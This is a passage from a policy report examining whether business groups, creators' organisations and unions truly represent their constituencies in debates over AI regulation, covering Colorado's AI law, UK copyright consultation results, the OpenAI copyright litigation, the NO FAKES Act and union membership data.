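The Chamber's strongest argument for small firms is about human review. The draft rules barred subordinates of the person who made the original decision from reviewing it. In a bakery where the owner does all the hiring, nobody on staff could review her decisions, because they all work for her. The Chamber asked the state to drop this condition. In October, Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, which would help a firm with no compliance staff even more than a large one.

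Other requests mainly help developers, and the chatbot exemption is the clearest example. If the bakery's owner asks a chatbot to rank applicants, the Chamber's wording would keep the chatbot's developer outside the law. The owner would still have to explain the result to anyone she turned down, though she may know very little about how the chatbot produced it.

Small businesses that buy AI tools are affected by what developers must tell their customers. Under the 2024 law, developers had to give customers documentation on subjects including possible biases and performance. Rice (2026) explains in *SB 189*, a comparison of the two for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the 2026 bill cut this to a general statement of uses, known risks and limitations. Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, wrote that stronger disclosure duties on developers could help employers decide which tools to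 buy. The Chamber asked only for guidance on whether developers could describe their training data in general terms. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, objected to the loss of developers' risk analyses and annual reports. On disclosure, the unions' request would have served a small buyer better than the Chamber's.

The 2026 law also dropped an exemption for employers with 50 or fewer full-time staff. Small employers lost less than this suggests, because the exemption covered duties such as annual impact assessments, which the new law abolished for everyone. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have widened the exemption, and another bill that year would have excused firms with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue, but neither passed. The attorney general probably could not restore an exemption by rule, but the Chamber could still have asked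 for longer deadlines or simpler notices for small employers. In September its only request for different treatment by size concerned the annual reports of chatbot operators.

Technology groups had made some of the same arguments earlier. Crenshaw asked the state to exclude software that forecasts that a shift needs "40 workers" but doesn't choose them. CCIA, a technology association, had used the same example in nearly the same words in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), which it filed in July, so the example did not start with a small firm writing to the Chamber in September. The two groups may have taken it from a shared member or law firm, and business groups often exchange drafts.

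Unions have been blunter in the dispute over who pays when an AI system discriminates. In August 2025, talks broke down on a bill that would have made developers liable for harm. Writing for the Colorado AFL-CIO, Forseth said in *Fighting against AI Discrimination and Overreach at the State Capitol* that the state and national chambers of commerce were "carrying the water for Google". The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) replied that it had negotiated in good faith and that the proposed system would have raised legal risks for all businesses.

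The Colorado Chamber's defence has some merit, since small buyers might also have faced claims. But shifting costs to developers would normally help the firms that buy from them. The CTA, an association of consumer technology companies, asked Colorado to place liability on whoever could best manage the risk. That is usually the developer if the software is faulty and the buyer if it is used carelessly.

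The 2026 bill divided liability roughly this way. A developer would answer for discrimination only if the customer had used the product as intended. The bill also restricted contracts in which one side agrees to cover the other's liability. This stops the bakery from demanding such cover from its supplier, though a large supplier would seldom have agreed. It also stops the supplier from shifting its own liability to the bakery in the small print.

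### Small-business groups with large backers

Some groups speak only for small firms but rely on much larger ones for funding. The App Association, also called ACT, is the best-documented case. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that most of its funding came from Apple, which was not a member. The association confirmed that Apple supplied more than half but said it was not beholden to the company. Former employees told Bloomberg that the share was much higher and that Apple played a dominant role in shaping the group's positions.

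ACT | The App Association responded to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI. The statement of interest in its response, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes its members as "entrepreneurs, innovators, and independent developers" and does not mention Apple. The association generally supported a wider text and data mining exception, a rule that lets AI developers copy protected works for training without a licence, as long as copyright owners could opt out. It asked for an opt-out that small firms could use easily and warned against copying the EU's duty to disclose training content.

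These positions seem different from what a large AI developer would ask for. For instance, the association wrote that the existing British exception for temporary copies does not cover AI training, which a developer relying on unlicensed works would be unlikely to volunteer. The association's members write software that others may copy, and they also use AI to write it, so they have reasons to want both protection and access. But the same mixture could suit Apple, which sells music and television as well as devices. Only a record of how members chose these positions could show whether the positions reflect the members' interests or Apple's.

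The association's president, Morgan Reed, has not always asked for leniency towards small firms. In KQED's 2024 report *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*, Reed said that a tiny company can hold millions of people's records and must take that as seriously as a large one.

The Connected Commerce Council, another Washington group, speaks for small firms that use online tools. CNBC reported in 2022 that Google and Amazon funded it and that some owners in its membership directory did not know they were members. Its director, Rob Retzlaff, replied that all its members had actively signed up. The council's *AI at Work* argues that differing state AI laws raise small firms' costs. Google had taken a similar position in its response on the AI Action Plan, asking the federal government to override such laws.

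The Connected Commerce Council supports its case with an online survey of 4,004 business leaders. *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026) reports that 59% would abandon AI tools if costs or regulatory burdens rose. Because the figure combines the two causes, an owner who would cancel a subscription after a price rise counts towards the 59% even if she wants stricter rules. Google and Amazon, which sell AI services, set some of those prices.

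Start-ups have different interests from shops, because many start-ups sell AI. The American Innovators Network began in 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. In Colorado its representative, Cameron Onumah, asked legislators not to let the right to correct violations expire after three years. Onumah called that right a "critical Band-Aid", particularly for small developers whose products are used by much larger companies. The request suits start-ups, since a young company may not learn of a fault in its product until a customer finds it.

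Its campaign in New York is harder to explain that way. The network lobbied against a state bill on catastrophic risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The bill would apply to companies with the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Meta, so very few start-ups would have had to comply. Some start-ups build their products on those models, however, and may fear higher prices or later releases. Investors also profit when start-ups succeed, so they have a real reason to care about rules that hold start-ups back. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it can benefit from lighter rules for the largest developers even when those rules don't help the start-ups it names.

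### Groups that ask their members

The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) sets its lobbying positions by balloting its members on policy questions. Each member gets one vote, however much it pays the NFIB, so a firm with 200 employees has the same say as a plumber who works alone.

A ballot's value still depends on its turnout and on its questions, which staff write. Holding ballots also doesn't prevent NFIB from taking outside money, and in 2010 it accepted $3.7 million from Crossroads GPS, a conservative political group. But when NFIB cites a ballot, an official can ask for the exact question, the date and the number of votes on each side, while the Chamber's figure of three million comes with no comparable details.

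In Europe, the DIGITAL SME Alliance brings together national associations of small technology firms. A member company has to influence its national association first, so the alliance's mandate is less direct than a ballot. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, the alliance argued that developers of large general-purpose models should have their own duties and not pass them down to the smaller companies that build on those models. The small-business group was therefore arguing for more regulation of large developers, which closely matches the interest of the bakery owner with her chatbot.

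Polls can reach firms that belong to no group, but their results on AI depend heavily on whom they ask. A 2025 NFIB survey of small employers found that 24% used AI, less than half the Chamber's figure for that year. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) put the share at 76% by March 2026, but only 14% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to edit an email has much less at stake in AI rules than someone who uses software to choose staff.

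Small-business owners also have more pressing worries than regulation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Business Index Q1 2026* (2026), a poll by the research company Ipsos, 53% of owners named inflation as their biggest challenge. The Heldrich Center's *Overview of Literature Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Small Businesses* (2026), from a research centre at Rutgers University, lists shortages of money, skills and infrastructure among the main barriers to using AI, along with concerns about privacy and bias. Owners who are concerned about privacy and bias may want some of the protections that business groups oppose on their behalf.

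### Where small and large firms agree

Conflicting state laws are a real problem for some small firms, whoever funds the campaign against those laws. Suppose a start-up sells hiring software in ten states and pays $10,000 for legal advice on each state's rules. The $100,000 total is a tenth of its revenue if it earns $1 million a year, but only 0.001% for a competitor that earns $10 billion. The start-up therefore has more reason to want a single set of rules.

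The owner of a single bakery in Pueblo has only Colorado's law to follow. The Connected Commerce Council counts nearly 100 AI laws that 38 states adopted in 2025, but almost none of them apply to her, and many concern subjects such as deepfakes or government agencies' own use of AI. Conflicting state laws might still raise her costs if her software supplier passed on its legal expenses.

Small and large firms agree less once Congress has to decide what the single set of rules should contain. Congress could override state laws without replacing them, which would spare the start-up its legal bills but also free large developers from the duties those laws impose. Or it could replace them with one national law that requires developers to tell customers about known faults in their products. The start-up would still have only one law to follow, and the bakery's owner would know more about the software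 before using it to turn anyone down.

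## Who speaks for writers, musicians, performers and artists?

Thousands of writers, musicians and artists have written to officials about AI. Most of them object to companies copying huge numbers of books, songs and pictures to train AI models, often without asking. Creators' groups find it easier to agree that this is unfair than to agree on what the law already forbids. They also have to deal with publishers, record labels and studios, which often own the rights to a creator's work and may license it to the same AI companies.

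### The British consultation on copyright

The British government consulted from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 on how copyright law should treat AI training. Britain's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. The government set out four options and said it preferred option 3. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in December, gives the first results, and its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the following March, gives a fuller analysis.

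| Option | What it would do | Support in online answers | Support with emails included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very low |
| 3 | Allow data mining unless the owner opts out, and make developers more open about their training material | 3% | 3% |

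The online column covers 10,112 answers to a questionnaire. The last column adds about 1,400 emailed responses, which brings the total to 11,520.

Under option 3, a photographer with pictures on her website would have had to attach a machine-readable notice to stop developers from copying them. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for creators' organisations, called this "impossible" for anyone with a large volume of work. Several AI developers also disliked option 3, because they expected that if opting out were easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. They preferred option 2. Opposition from both sides partly explains why option 3 did badly.

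Over 3,000 responses were based on templates that organisations had distributed, and officials recorded each one separately. The government had promised that people would read every response without AI, and about eighty officials did so.

Option 1 had a majority without the template responses. Even if all 3,000 of them backed it, about 6,300 of the other 8,500 responses (74%) did too.

But respondents were self-selected. The British creative industries employ about 2.4 million people, on an official definition that includes software, so the 11,520 responses would amount to less than 0.5% of that workforce even if every one had come from a creator. Campaigners also worked hard to get people involved. Musicians released an album of silent recordings from empty studios, and its track titles spelled out a demand that the government not legalise "music theft" for the benefit of AI companies, according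 to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the rights holders' campaign as "well-coordinated" in *A Year On from UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An illustrator who quietly uses an image generator, or a session musician with no opinion on data mining, had much less reason to fill in a long questionnaire.

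The figures are therefore good evidence that creators who cared enough to reply overwhelmingly opposed the exception, but they cannot show what share of all creators opposed it.

### What the government decided

On 18 March 2026 the British government announced that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out. It cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in technology and foreign law. The reversal is better evidence of influence than the overlap between industry's requests and the American AI Action Plan, because ministers gave up a policy they had publicly favoured.

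The campaign had stopped a change that creators feared, but the government did not adopt option 1 either. It promised not to change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work. Creators had asked for a law requiring developers to disclose their training material. The government instead offered to develop "best practice" with industry while it watched how such laws worked abroad. It also declined to extend British copyright law to models trained in other countries, which include most of the largest ones, because it feared that developers would withdraw them from Britain. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

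### Did creators speak with one voice?

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences to copy books and magazines and passes the fees to publishers, authors and artists. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, said the online results showed "overwhelming support for a licensing-based approach to AI training". CLA was preparing a collective licence for AI training at the time, so it had a commercial interest in this reading, but the figures support her claim.

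Respondents' opinions were more varied than their choice of options. Some were strongly negative about AI in general, while others saw benefits for creative work and objected only to how developers behaved. Many who chose option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted disclosure rules that would help them enforce it. The views of the 81% who chose option 1 and the 10% who chose option 0 were therefore closer than they look.

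Rights holders also disagreed about the exception itself. RELX, which publishes academic journals and sells data analysis tools, thought option 3 could "bridge the gap" between rights holders and AI companies if it came with the right safeguards. As a publisher, RELX would gain from stronger copyright, but as a software company it would gain from easier access to other people's material. A publishers' association that included RELX would have had difficulty presenting its members as unanimous on the exception.

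Experiences with licensing varied even more. The Independent Publishers Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. The Association of Independent Music, which represents small record labels, said that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached its members. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small.

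A publisher that expected to sell licences and a novelist who wanted to refuse them could both choose option 1. The government acknowledged that it was unclear how much licence income would reach individuals and small firms. The consultation grouped creators and the companies that hold their rights together against AI developers, but it could not show how creators and those companies would divide the money.

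### Two groups that speak for authors

Two American organisations with similar names have opposed each other on AI training since 2023. The Authors Guild is a long-established membership body for professional writers. The Authors Alliance, which scholars in Berkeley founded in 2014, supports authors who want their work to reach as many people as possible. Both responded when the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, asked for views on AI in 2023.

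The Authors Guild and Authors Alliance disagree about fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market. The table compares what the two groups told the Copyright Office (Authors Guild, 2023; Authors Alliance, 2023).

| Question | Authors Guild | Authors Alliance |
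|---|---|---|
| What does a model take from a book? | The author's own expression, meaning her choice and arrangement of words | Material for a new purpose, which makes the use "transformative" and favours fair use |
| Does training harm the market for the book? | Yes, because AI can produce text that displaces the original | Very unlikely, because a chatbot is no substitute for a book someone wants to read |
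| Could developers license the books? | Yes, and the Guild was helping to build a collective system | No, because there are too many works, many owners are untraceable and no suitable body exists to run a scheme |

Events have since supported the Guild's position on licensing, at least for books. Publishers have signed deals with AI companies, and CLA announced its collective licence. But a licence that covers known publishers' catalogues does not help a developer find the owners of millions of web pages and out-of-print works. The Guild had allowed for this difference, writing that copying some lower-value material might be fair use in some circumstances.

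The Guild's reply comments mention no vote by members. The Alliance relied on stories from authors, some of whom used AI to generate ideas, edit drafts or design covers for self-published books. Researchers used it for literature reviews, and the Alliance thought it could also help scientists who are not native English speakers. These accounts show that such authors exist, but not how many there are or whether they agree with the Alliance about fair use.

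The disagreement reflects two ways of earning a living. A novelist who depends on sales loses income if readers switch to cheaper AI-generated books. An academic usually earns a salary, and she gains when other people read, cite and analyse her articles. Often only fair use allows her to do the same with theirs. Each group's allies share its interests. In March 2026 the Guild joined three publishers' associations in a brief against Anthropic, according to STM, one of those associations. The Alliance filed its 2023 reply comments with a library coalition, the Library Copyright Alliance (*Authors Alliance and LCA Reply Comments for Policy Study on Artificial Intelligence*), and it thanks its university partners for their support in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Each group may describe its own constituency accurately, but an official would be wrong to treat either as speaking for all authors.

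### The OpenAI briefs

The same dispute is now before a federal court in New York, where more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft are being handled together. The Guild is one of the plaintiffs, alongside novelists such as John Grisham and Jodi Picoult. In September 2026, the Guild asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to rule without a trial that the companies had infringed copyright (Authors Guild, 2026). The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI's models pose "an existential threat to those who write and publish books", and that OpenAI had downloaded books from pirate websites. The Justice Department took the other side and urged the court to treat training as fair use.

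The Alliance was not a party, so it filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers the court an argument. It argued mainly against market dilution, the theory that AI-generated books can harm a novelist by crowding out hers, even if none copies her text. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains the Alliance's view that this is "ordinary competition", which copyright was never meant to prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gave the court the example that Julia Quinn, the author of *Bridgerton*, cannot use copyright law to stop readers from choosing AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from it.

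In 2023 the Alliance called harm to the market highly unlikely. By 2026 its main argument was that lost sales of this kind would not count even if they occurred. The Alliance also warned the court that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepted market dilution might later have to consider it in a case about human writers who build on earlier books.

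It has been difficult to establish how many sales authors are losing in the copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) reports that in October Judge Stein excluded a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict over funding. The author denies this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the exclusion.

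Groups on both sides also counted the briefs. The Copyright Alliance, a coalition that includes media companies and individual creators, published Harfield (2026), *Majority of 'In Re*, whose title states that most of the briefs supported copyright owners. Albanese's count that day was 26 of 52, or half. Hendrix (2026), *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Judge Stein had approved 56 briefs by 6 November. Kang's final count is 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the companies and eight for neither. Even an accurate count shows little about creators, since one brief may come from a single professor and another from several unions.

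Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in its brief that a strong market for AI licences already exists. Copyright Alliance (2023) had told the Copyright Office that it represented "the copyright interests of over 2 million individual creators". Like the U.S. Chamber's three million businesses, those creators had not necessarily approved the group's position. Creators and media companies share an interest in being able to demand payment from AI developers, but their interests conflict once a developer pays.

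The parties had finished their written arguments by 24 November, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

### How publishers and authors divide the money

When the Guild and the three publishers' associations filed their joint brief against Anthropic, their leaders said that licensing was producing "fairer outcomes for all involved" (Publishers Weekly, *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic*, 2026). Outside court, the Guild has disputed whether publishers' terms are fair to authors.

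In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to license their work for three years to an AI company, which news reports identified as Microsoft. HarperCollins would keep another $2,500. Authors could refuse, and the Authors Guild welcomed that choice. But it objected to the equal split, because it believed that authors had usually kept the right to license AI training and that the publisher was acting more like an agent. Literary agents typically take 15%, which would have been $750 of the $5,000.

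Publishers can reply that they paid to edit and promote the book, and that an AI company would rather sign one contract for thousands of titles than negotiate with thousands of authors. These are good reasons for paying the publisher something, but not necessarily half.

Academic authors often have less choice. They commonly sign over the rights to a journal article when they publish it, so the publisher may not need to ask them before selling access to it. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to some of its content for an initial fee of more than $10 million. Some academics complained that they had learned of the deal from the news, and the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, raised concerns about the lack of consultation.

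This complicates the British result. A law requiring a licence "in all cases" would make developers get permission from the copyright holder, which for many journal articles is the publisher. An academic who chose option 1 because she wanted a say over her own work might gain nothing from such a law unless her contract also changed. This also gives the Authors Alliance a reason to doubt that compulsory licensing would benefit the people it represents.

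In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles before legal costs. For most trade books, the settlement split the money equally between author and publisher unless their contract provided otherwise. The payment compensated them for piracy and did not license future training. Publishers could still cite the equal split as a precedent in later negotiations, though the Authors Guild had objected to the same division in HarperCollins's offer.

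### Record labels and AI music companies

A song can have more owners than a book. As the UK government explains, different people may own the music and the lyrics, while the producer of a recording and its performers have separate rights. A record label that owns a recording can license it to an AI company, but the company may also need permission from the songwriter or her publisher.

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs from written instructions. The labels accused both companies of copying recordings without permission and said they were suing partly to protect artists. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service due in 2026. The following month Warner settled with both Udio and Suno, which left two of the three labels as business partners of companies they had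 sued.

Settling may still have served the artists. A label that wins damages gets one payment, while a licence can bring income for years and may let artists set conditions. Warner said that its artists and songwriters would control whether their names, voices, likenesses and compositions appeared in new AI-generated music. That promise covered what the software produces, but did not clearly give artists the right to keep their old recordings out of the training material.

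The Music Artists Coalition, an American group that represents recording artists, wanted to know how Universal would share the proceeds from Udio. Its founder, the music manager Irving Azoff, warned that in earlier partnerships "artists end up on the sidelines with scraps". British musicians' groups had made more detailed demands in 2023 through the Council of Music Makers, whose members include the Musicians' Union and the Ivors Academy, a songwriters' body. They wanted AI companies to get each music-maker's explicit consent, even where a label owned the recording, and to give music-makers a fair share of any income.

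Songwriters have also addressed officials separately from the labels. In the American inquiry, the Society of Composers & Lyricists filed joint comments with two other songwriters' groups, as it records in *The SCL Joins in Comments to US Copyright Office on Generative AI*. Filing separately lets songwriters raise matters, such as how income is divided, that a coalition including labels may prefer to leave out.

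The labels mainly argue that the contracts already settle these questions, because an artist who transferred her recordings in return for an advance and royalties accepted that the label would decide how to sell them. But most of these contracts predate software that can learn from a singer's recordings and generate music that competes with hers. An artist who agreed in 1995 to "all uses now known or later developed" could not have put a price on this use. The public also can't check how labels divide AI income, because the settlement terms are largely confidential.

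### Performers and the NO FAKES Act

Copyright can protect a recording but generally not the sound of a person's voice. An American actor whose voice is cloned must therefore rely on state laws, which differ widely. Members of both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in Congress in April 2025. The bill would create a national right to control digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or likeness.

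SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and recording artists, supports the bill, as do the trade associations for film studios and record labels and the technology companies YouTube and OpenAI. These groups seldom agree on AI, but each would gain something from the bill. Performers would get the right to refuse a replica, while studios could rely on exceptions for uses such as documentaries and parody. Online platforms could avoid liability for their users' uploads if they removed unauthorised replicas after a complaint.

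A living performer could not sell the right outright but could license it under these conditions:

- The licence must be in writing, and the performer or an authorised representative must sign it.
- It must describe the intended uses of the replica in reasonably specific terms.
- It can last no more than ten years, or five for a child, and a child's licence ends at eighteen.
- These requirements do not apply if a union contract that covers digital replicas governs the licence.

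Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, raised the main objection on performers' behalf at a House hearing in February 2024, when Congress was considering early proposals of this kind. She warned against any law that let a company gain control of another person's digital replica. The new right would give record labels something valuable to demand from singers. A 20-year-old who needs a recording contract, for example, might have to grant the label an exclusive licence to replicate her voice, and might then need its permission to license her own voice to someone else.

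Supporters replied by pointing to limits on licences. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued for limiting their duration at a Senate hearing that April. The version introduced in July 2024 included the ten-year limit and the ban on outright sale. It would also let a label with an exclusive recording contract sue over unauthorised replicas of its artist, which would help a singer who could not afford to sue.

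These limits address the worst case, in which a young performer signs away the rights to her voice for life. They do less to correct unequal bargaining power. Ten years can cover most of a pop singer's career, and a label could ask for a renewal in return for releasing her next album. Much would also depend on how courts interpreted "reasonably specific". The exemption for union contracts is based on the assumption that collective bargaining will protect performers at least as well, which is more plausible where members vote on the terms. A performer outside the union would have only the bill's minimum protections.

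The British government also found that respondents in several sectors supported stronger protection against replicas but did not agree on its form or on whom it should cover. In March 2026 the government proposed only to explore the options, including a new personality right.

### What surveys of creators found

Several creators' groups have surveyed their members, which provides a partial check on the consultation results. The Authors Guild did so in 2023 and the Society of Authors in January 2024. ALCS, which collects money owed to British writers, also released results in 2024, as did GEMA and SACEM, which collect royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany and France.

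| Survey | Responses | Had used generative AI | Another finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Over 1,700 | 23% | 90% thought writers should receive payment if their work trains AI |
| Society of Authors | 787 | 22% | 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had already lost work to AI |
| ALCS | About 13,500 | Not compared here | 81% would want to join a collective licensing scheme if it paid them |
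| GEMA and SACEM | 15,073 | 35% | 71% feared that AI would stop creators from earning a living |

All of these organisations campaign on AI or collect royalties, and their members chose whether to answer the surveys. The Society of Authors had about 12,500 members, so at most 6% of them took part. A translator who had just lost a client had more reason to reply than one with steady work, which may have raised the figure for lost work. The surveys are also old for such a fast-changing technology, and many more creators have probably tried AI since.

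The demand for payment is harder to attribute to who chose to reply, since nearly all the Guild's respondents share it and the consultation also suggests support for it. The ALCS result shows that many writers would accept AI training in return for payment, which the British questionnaire could not easily show. A group that demanded a complete ban on training would therefore go against the views of many writers it represents. So would a group that agreed to a licence without asking them, because writers who are willing to join a scheme have not necessarily agreed to its terms.

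### Creators who use AI

Technology groups also speak for creators, especially those who work with AI. *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) describes Chamber of Progress's part in the Copyright Office's inquiry. In August 2026, the group joined EFF in a brief for a California case in which authors are suing the developers of an AI model. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) argues that copyright should prevent infringement but leave "creative competition" alone. In a separate case brought by music publishers, EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that AI training and use serve copyright's purposes. CCIA, NetChoice and AI Progress told the California court that copyright exists to promote progress, not "protectionism".

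These groups draw attention to people whom the creators' organisations can overlook. A self-published novelist who can't afford a designer might give up on a book if she couldn't generate its cover with AI. A disabled musician may use AI to record parts that she can't physically play. Neither is likely to have a lobbyist, and both would lose something if courts or governments made these tools much more expensive.

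But a creator who uses AI may still want the developer to pay for the work the AI was trained on. There is rough evidence of this in the Guild's survey, where 90% of respondents wanted writers to be paid for training and 23% used AI. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents were in both groups, which is more than half of the AI users. A technology group that cites such users to defend unlicensed training may be speaking for a minority of them.

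## Do unions' positions on AI match those of workers?

In June 2026 the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA announced that 91% of voting members had approved a contract with new terms on AI-generated actors. Few of the groups that comment on AI rules could cite a similar vote. Unions have a stronger formal mandate than most of these groups because members elect their leaders, send delegates to conventions and often vote on contracts. But nine in ten American workers do not belong to a union, and members who vote for a contract or a president have not necessarily approved what the union tells officials about AI.

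### What members vote on

Federal law requires unions with private-sector members to elect their officers, at least every three years for locals and every five for national unions. Locals must do this by secret ballot of their members. National unions can do the same or have the officers elected by delegates whom members chose by secret ballot. The law does not require a vote on contracts, but many unions' own rules do.

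The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has nearly 1.9 million members, sets its policies at a convention every two years. More than 3,000 delegates attended in July 2026, about one for every 600 members. Only a local, a state federation or the union's executive council may submit a resolution (AFT, 2026), so a teacher with a view on chatbots has to persuade her local first.

Delegates usually vote on resolutions by voice or a show of hands, according to AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026), so there is often no count. In elections for national officers, a delegate's vote carries more weight if she represents more members, and she must sign her ballot. The signature makes it possible to hold her to account, but it also lets the people who count the ballots see how she voted.

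Sparks (2026) reported in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* that the delegates re-elected the president, Randi Weingarten, to a tenth two-year term. Michels would have predicted such long tenure, although Weingarten has to win an election for each term. A delegate may support her for her record on pay but disagree with her about AI, so a convention resolution on AI is better evidence of what members want on AI than the election of a president.

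### Workers outside unions

In 2025, 10.0% of American employees, or 14.7 million people, belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 20.1% in 1983. Membership is now much higher among public employees (32.9%) than in the private sector (5.9%), according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026). In the United Kingdom, about 22% of employees belonged to a union in 2024.

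Union membership in the US is lowest in some of the office jobs where employers can most easily use AI. In 2025, 1.5% of employees in finance and 2.1% in professional and business services belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026). These figures leave out the self-employed, such as freelance illustrators and many delivery drivers.

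Unions also bargain for some people who never joined. The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* puts the number of workers with union representation at 16.5 million. About 1.8 million of them are not members. Unions must represent these workers fairly, but the workers usually cannot vote on the contract or the union's leaders.

Union statements on AI often concern many more workers than the unions' members. In spring 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank whose funders include unions, led a letter to Congress with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and two other groups. The letter, published as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), warned that employers' use of AI could affect "workers across the country". The unions involved could show that their members had elected them, but not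 that the other 90% of employees had authorised anyone to write on their behalf.

### Do unions follow their members' views or shape them?

When members agree with their union, the union may have adopted their opinion or persuaded them of its own. Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit tried to separate these two explanations in *Informed Preferences?* (2017), a study of American workers' views on foreign trade.

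Union members were closer to their unions' positions on trade than other workers were. This could simply be because people who already distrusted trade agreements were more likely to join. Kim and Margalit tested this using differences in state law. Employees in unionised workplaces could decline to join or pay in some states but had much less choice in others. If this self-selection explained the gap between members and non-members, the gap should have been larger where joining was voluntary. The researchers estimated that self-selection explained at most a quarter of the gap.

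They also studied a reversal by the United Auto Workers. The union had opposed a trade agreement with South Korea, but supported it in December 2010 after negotiators changed the terms for cars. Its members' views moved toward the union's new position. This is fairly strong evidence that the union persuaded them, although the better terms for cars may have changed some members' minds directly.

John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi's *In the Interest of Others* (2013) compares several unions to explain how leaders gain this influence. They include the Teamsters, originally a truck drivers' union, and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers on the American west coast. The dockworkers' union has repeatedly asked members to give up pay for political causes, for instance by refusing to unload South African cargo to protest apartheid. Ahlquist and Levi argue that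 members accept such requests when their leaders have won them good contracts and remain under the members' control. In related research with Amanda Clayton, they found that the dockworkers were more hostile to free trade than similar people outside the union, even though more trade means more ships to unload.

Both studies concern trade and political activism, so they cannot show how much unions shape opinions about AI. But AI is a newer and more technical subject, and many members probably first hear about a bill on workplace software from their union. A survey taken after a union's campaign may therefore partly reflect the campaign's influence. The views are still the members' own, since the union may have told them something true about software that their employer had not mentioned.

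### What unions ask for and what workers tell pollsters

Unions' demands on AI tend to be specific to the job. The Teamsters backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both. He also vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a 2025 bill sponsored by the California Labor Federation that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage* reports that National Nurses United opposes "unproven or unsafe AI in clinical settings" and that journalists demand that no newsroom publish AI-written work without human oversight.

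The table compares these demands with four surveys. Three are by the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, and one is by National Nurses United.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, December 2022 | 11,004 US adults | Whether they favoured or opposed employers using AI to make a final hiring decision | 71% opposed, 7% in favour |
| Pew, autumn 2023 | 2,531 public school teachers | Whether AI tools do more harm or more good in schools | 25% more harm, 6% more good, 32% an equal mix, 35% unsure |
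| National Nurses United, early 2024 | More than 2,300 nurses | Whether they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | 60% did not |
| Pew, October 2024 | 5,273 employed US adults | How they felt about future uses of AI at work, with more than one answer allowed | 52% worried, 36% hopeful |

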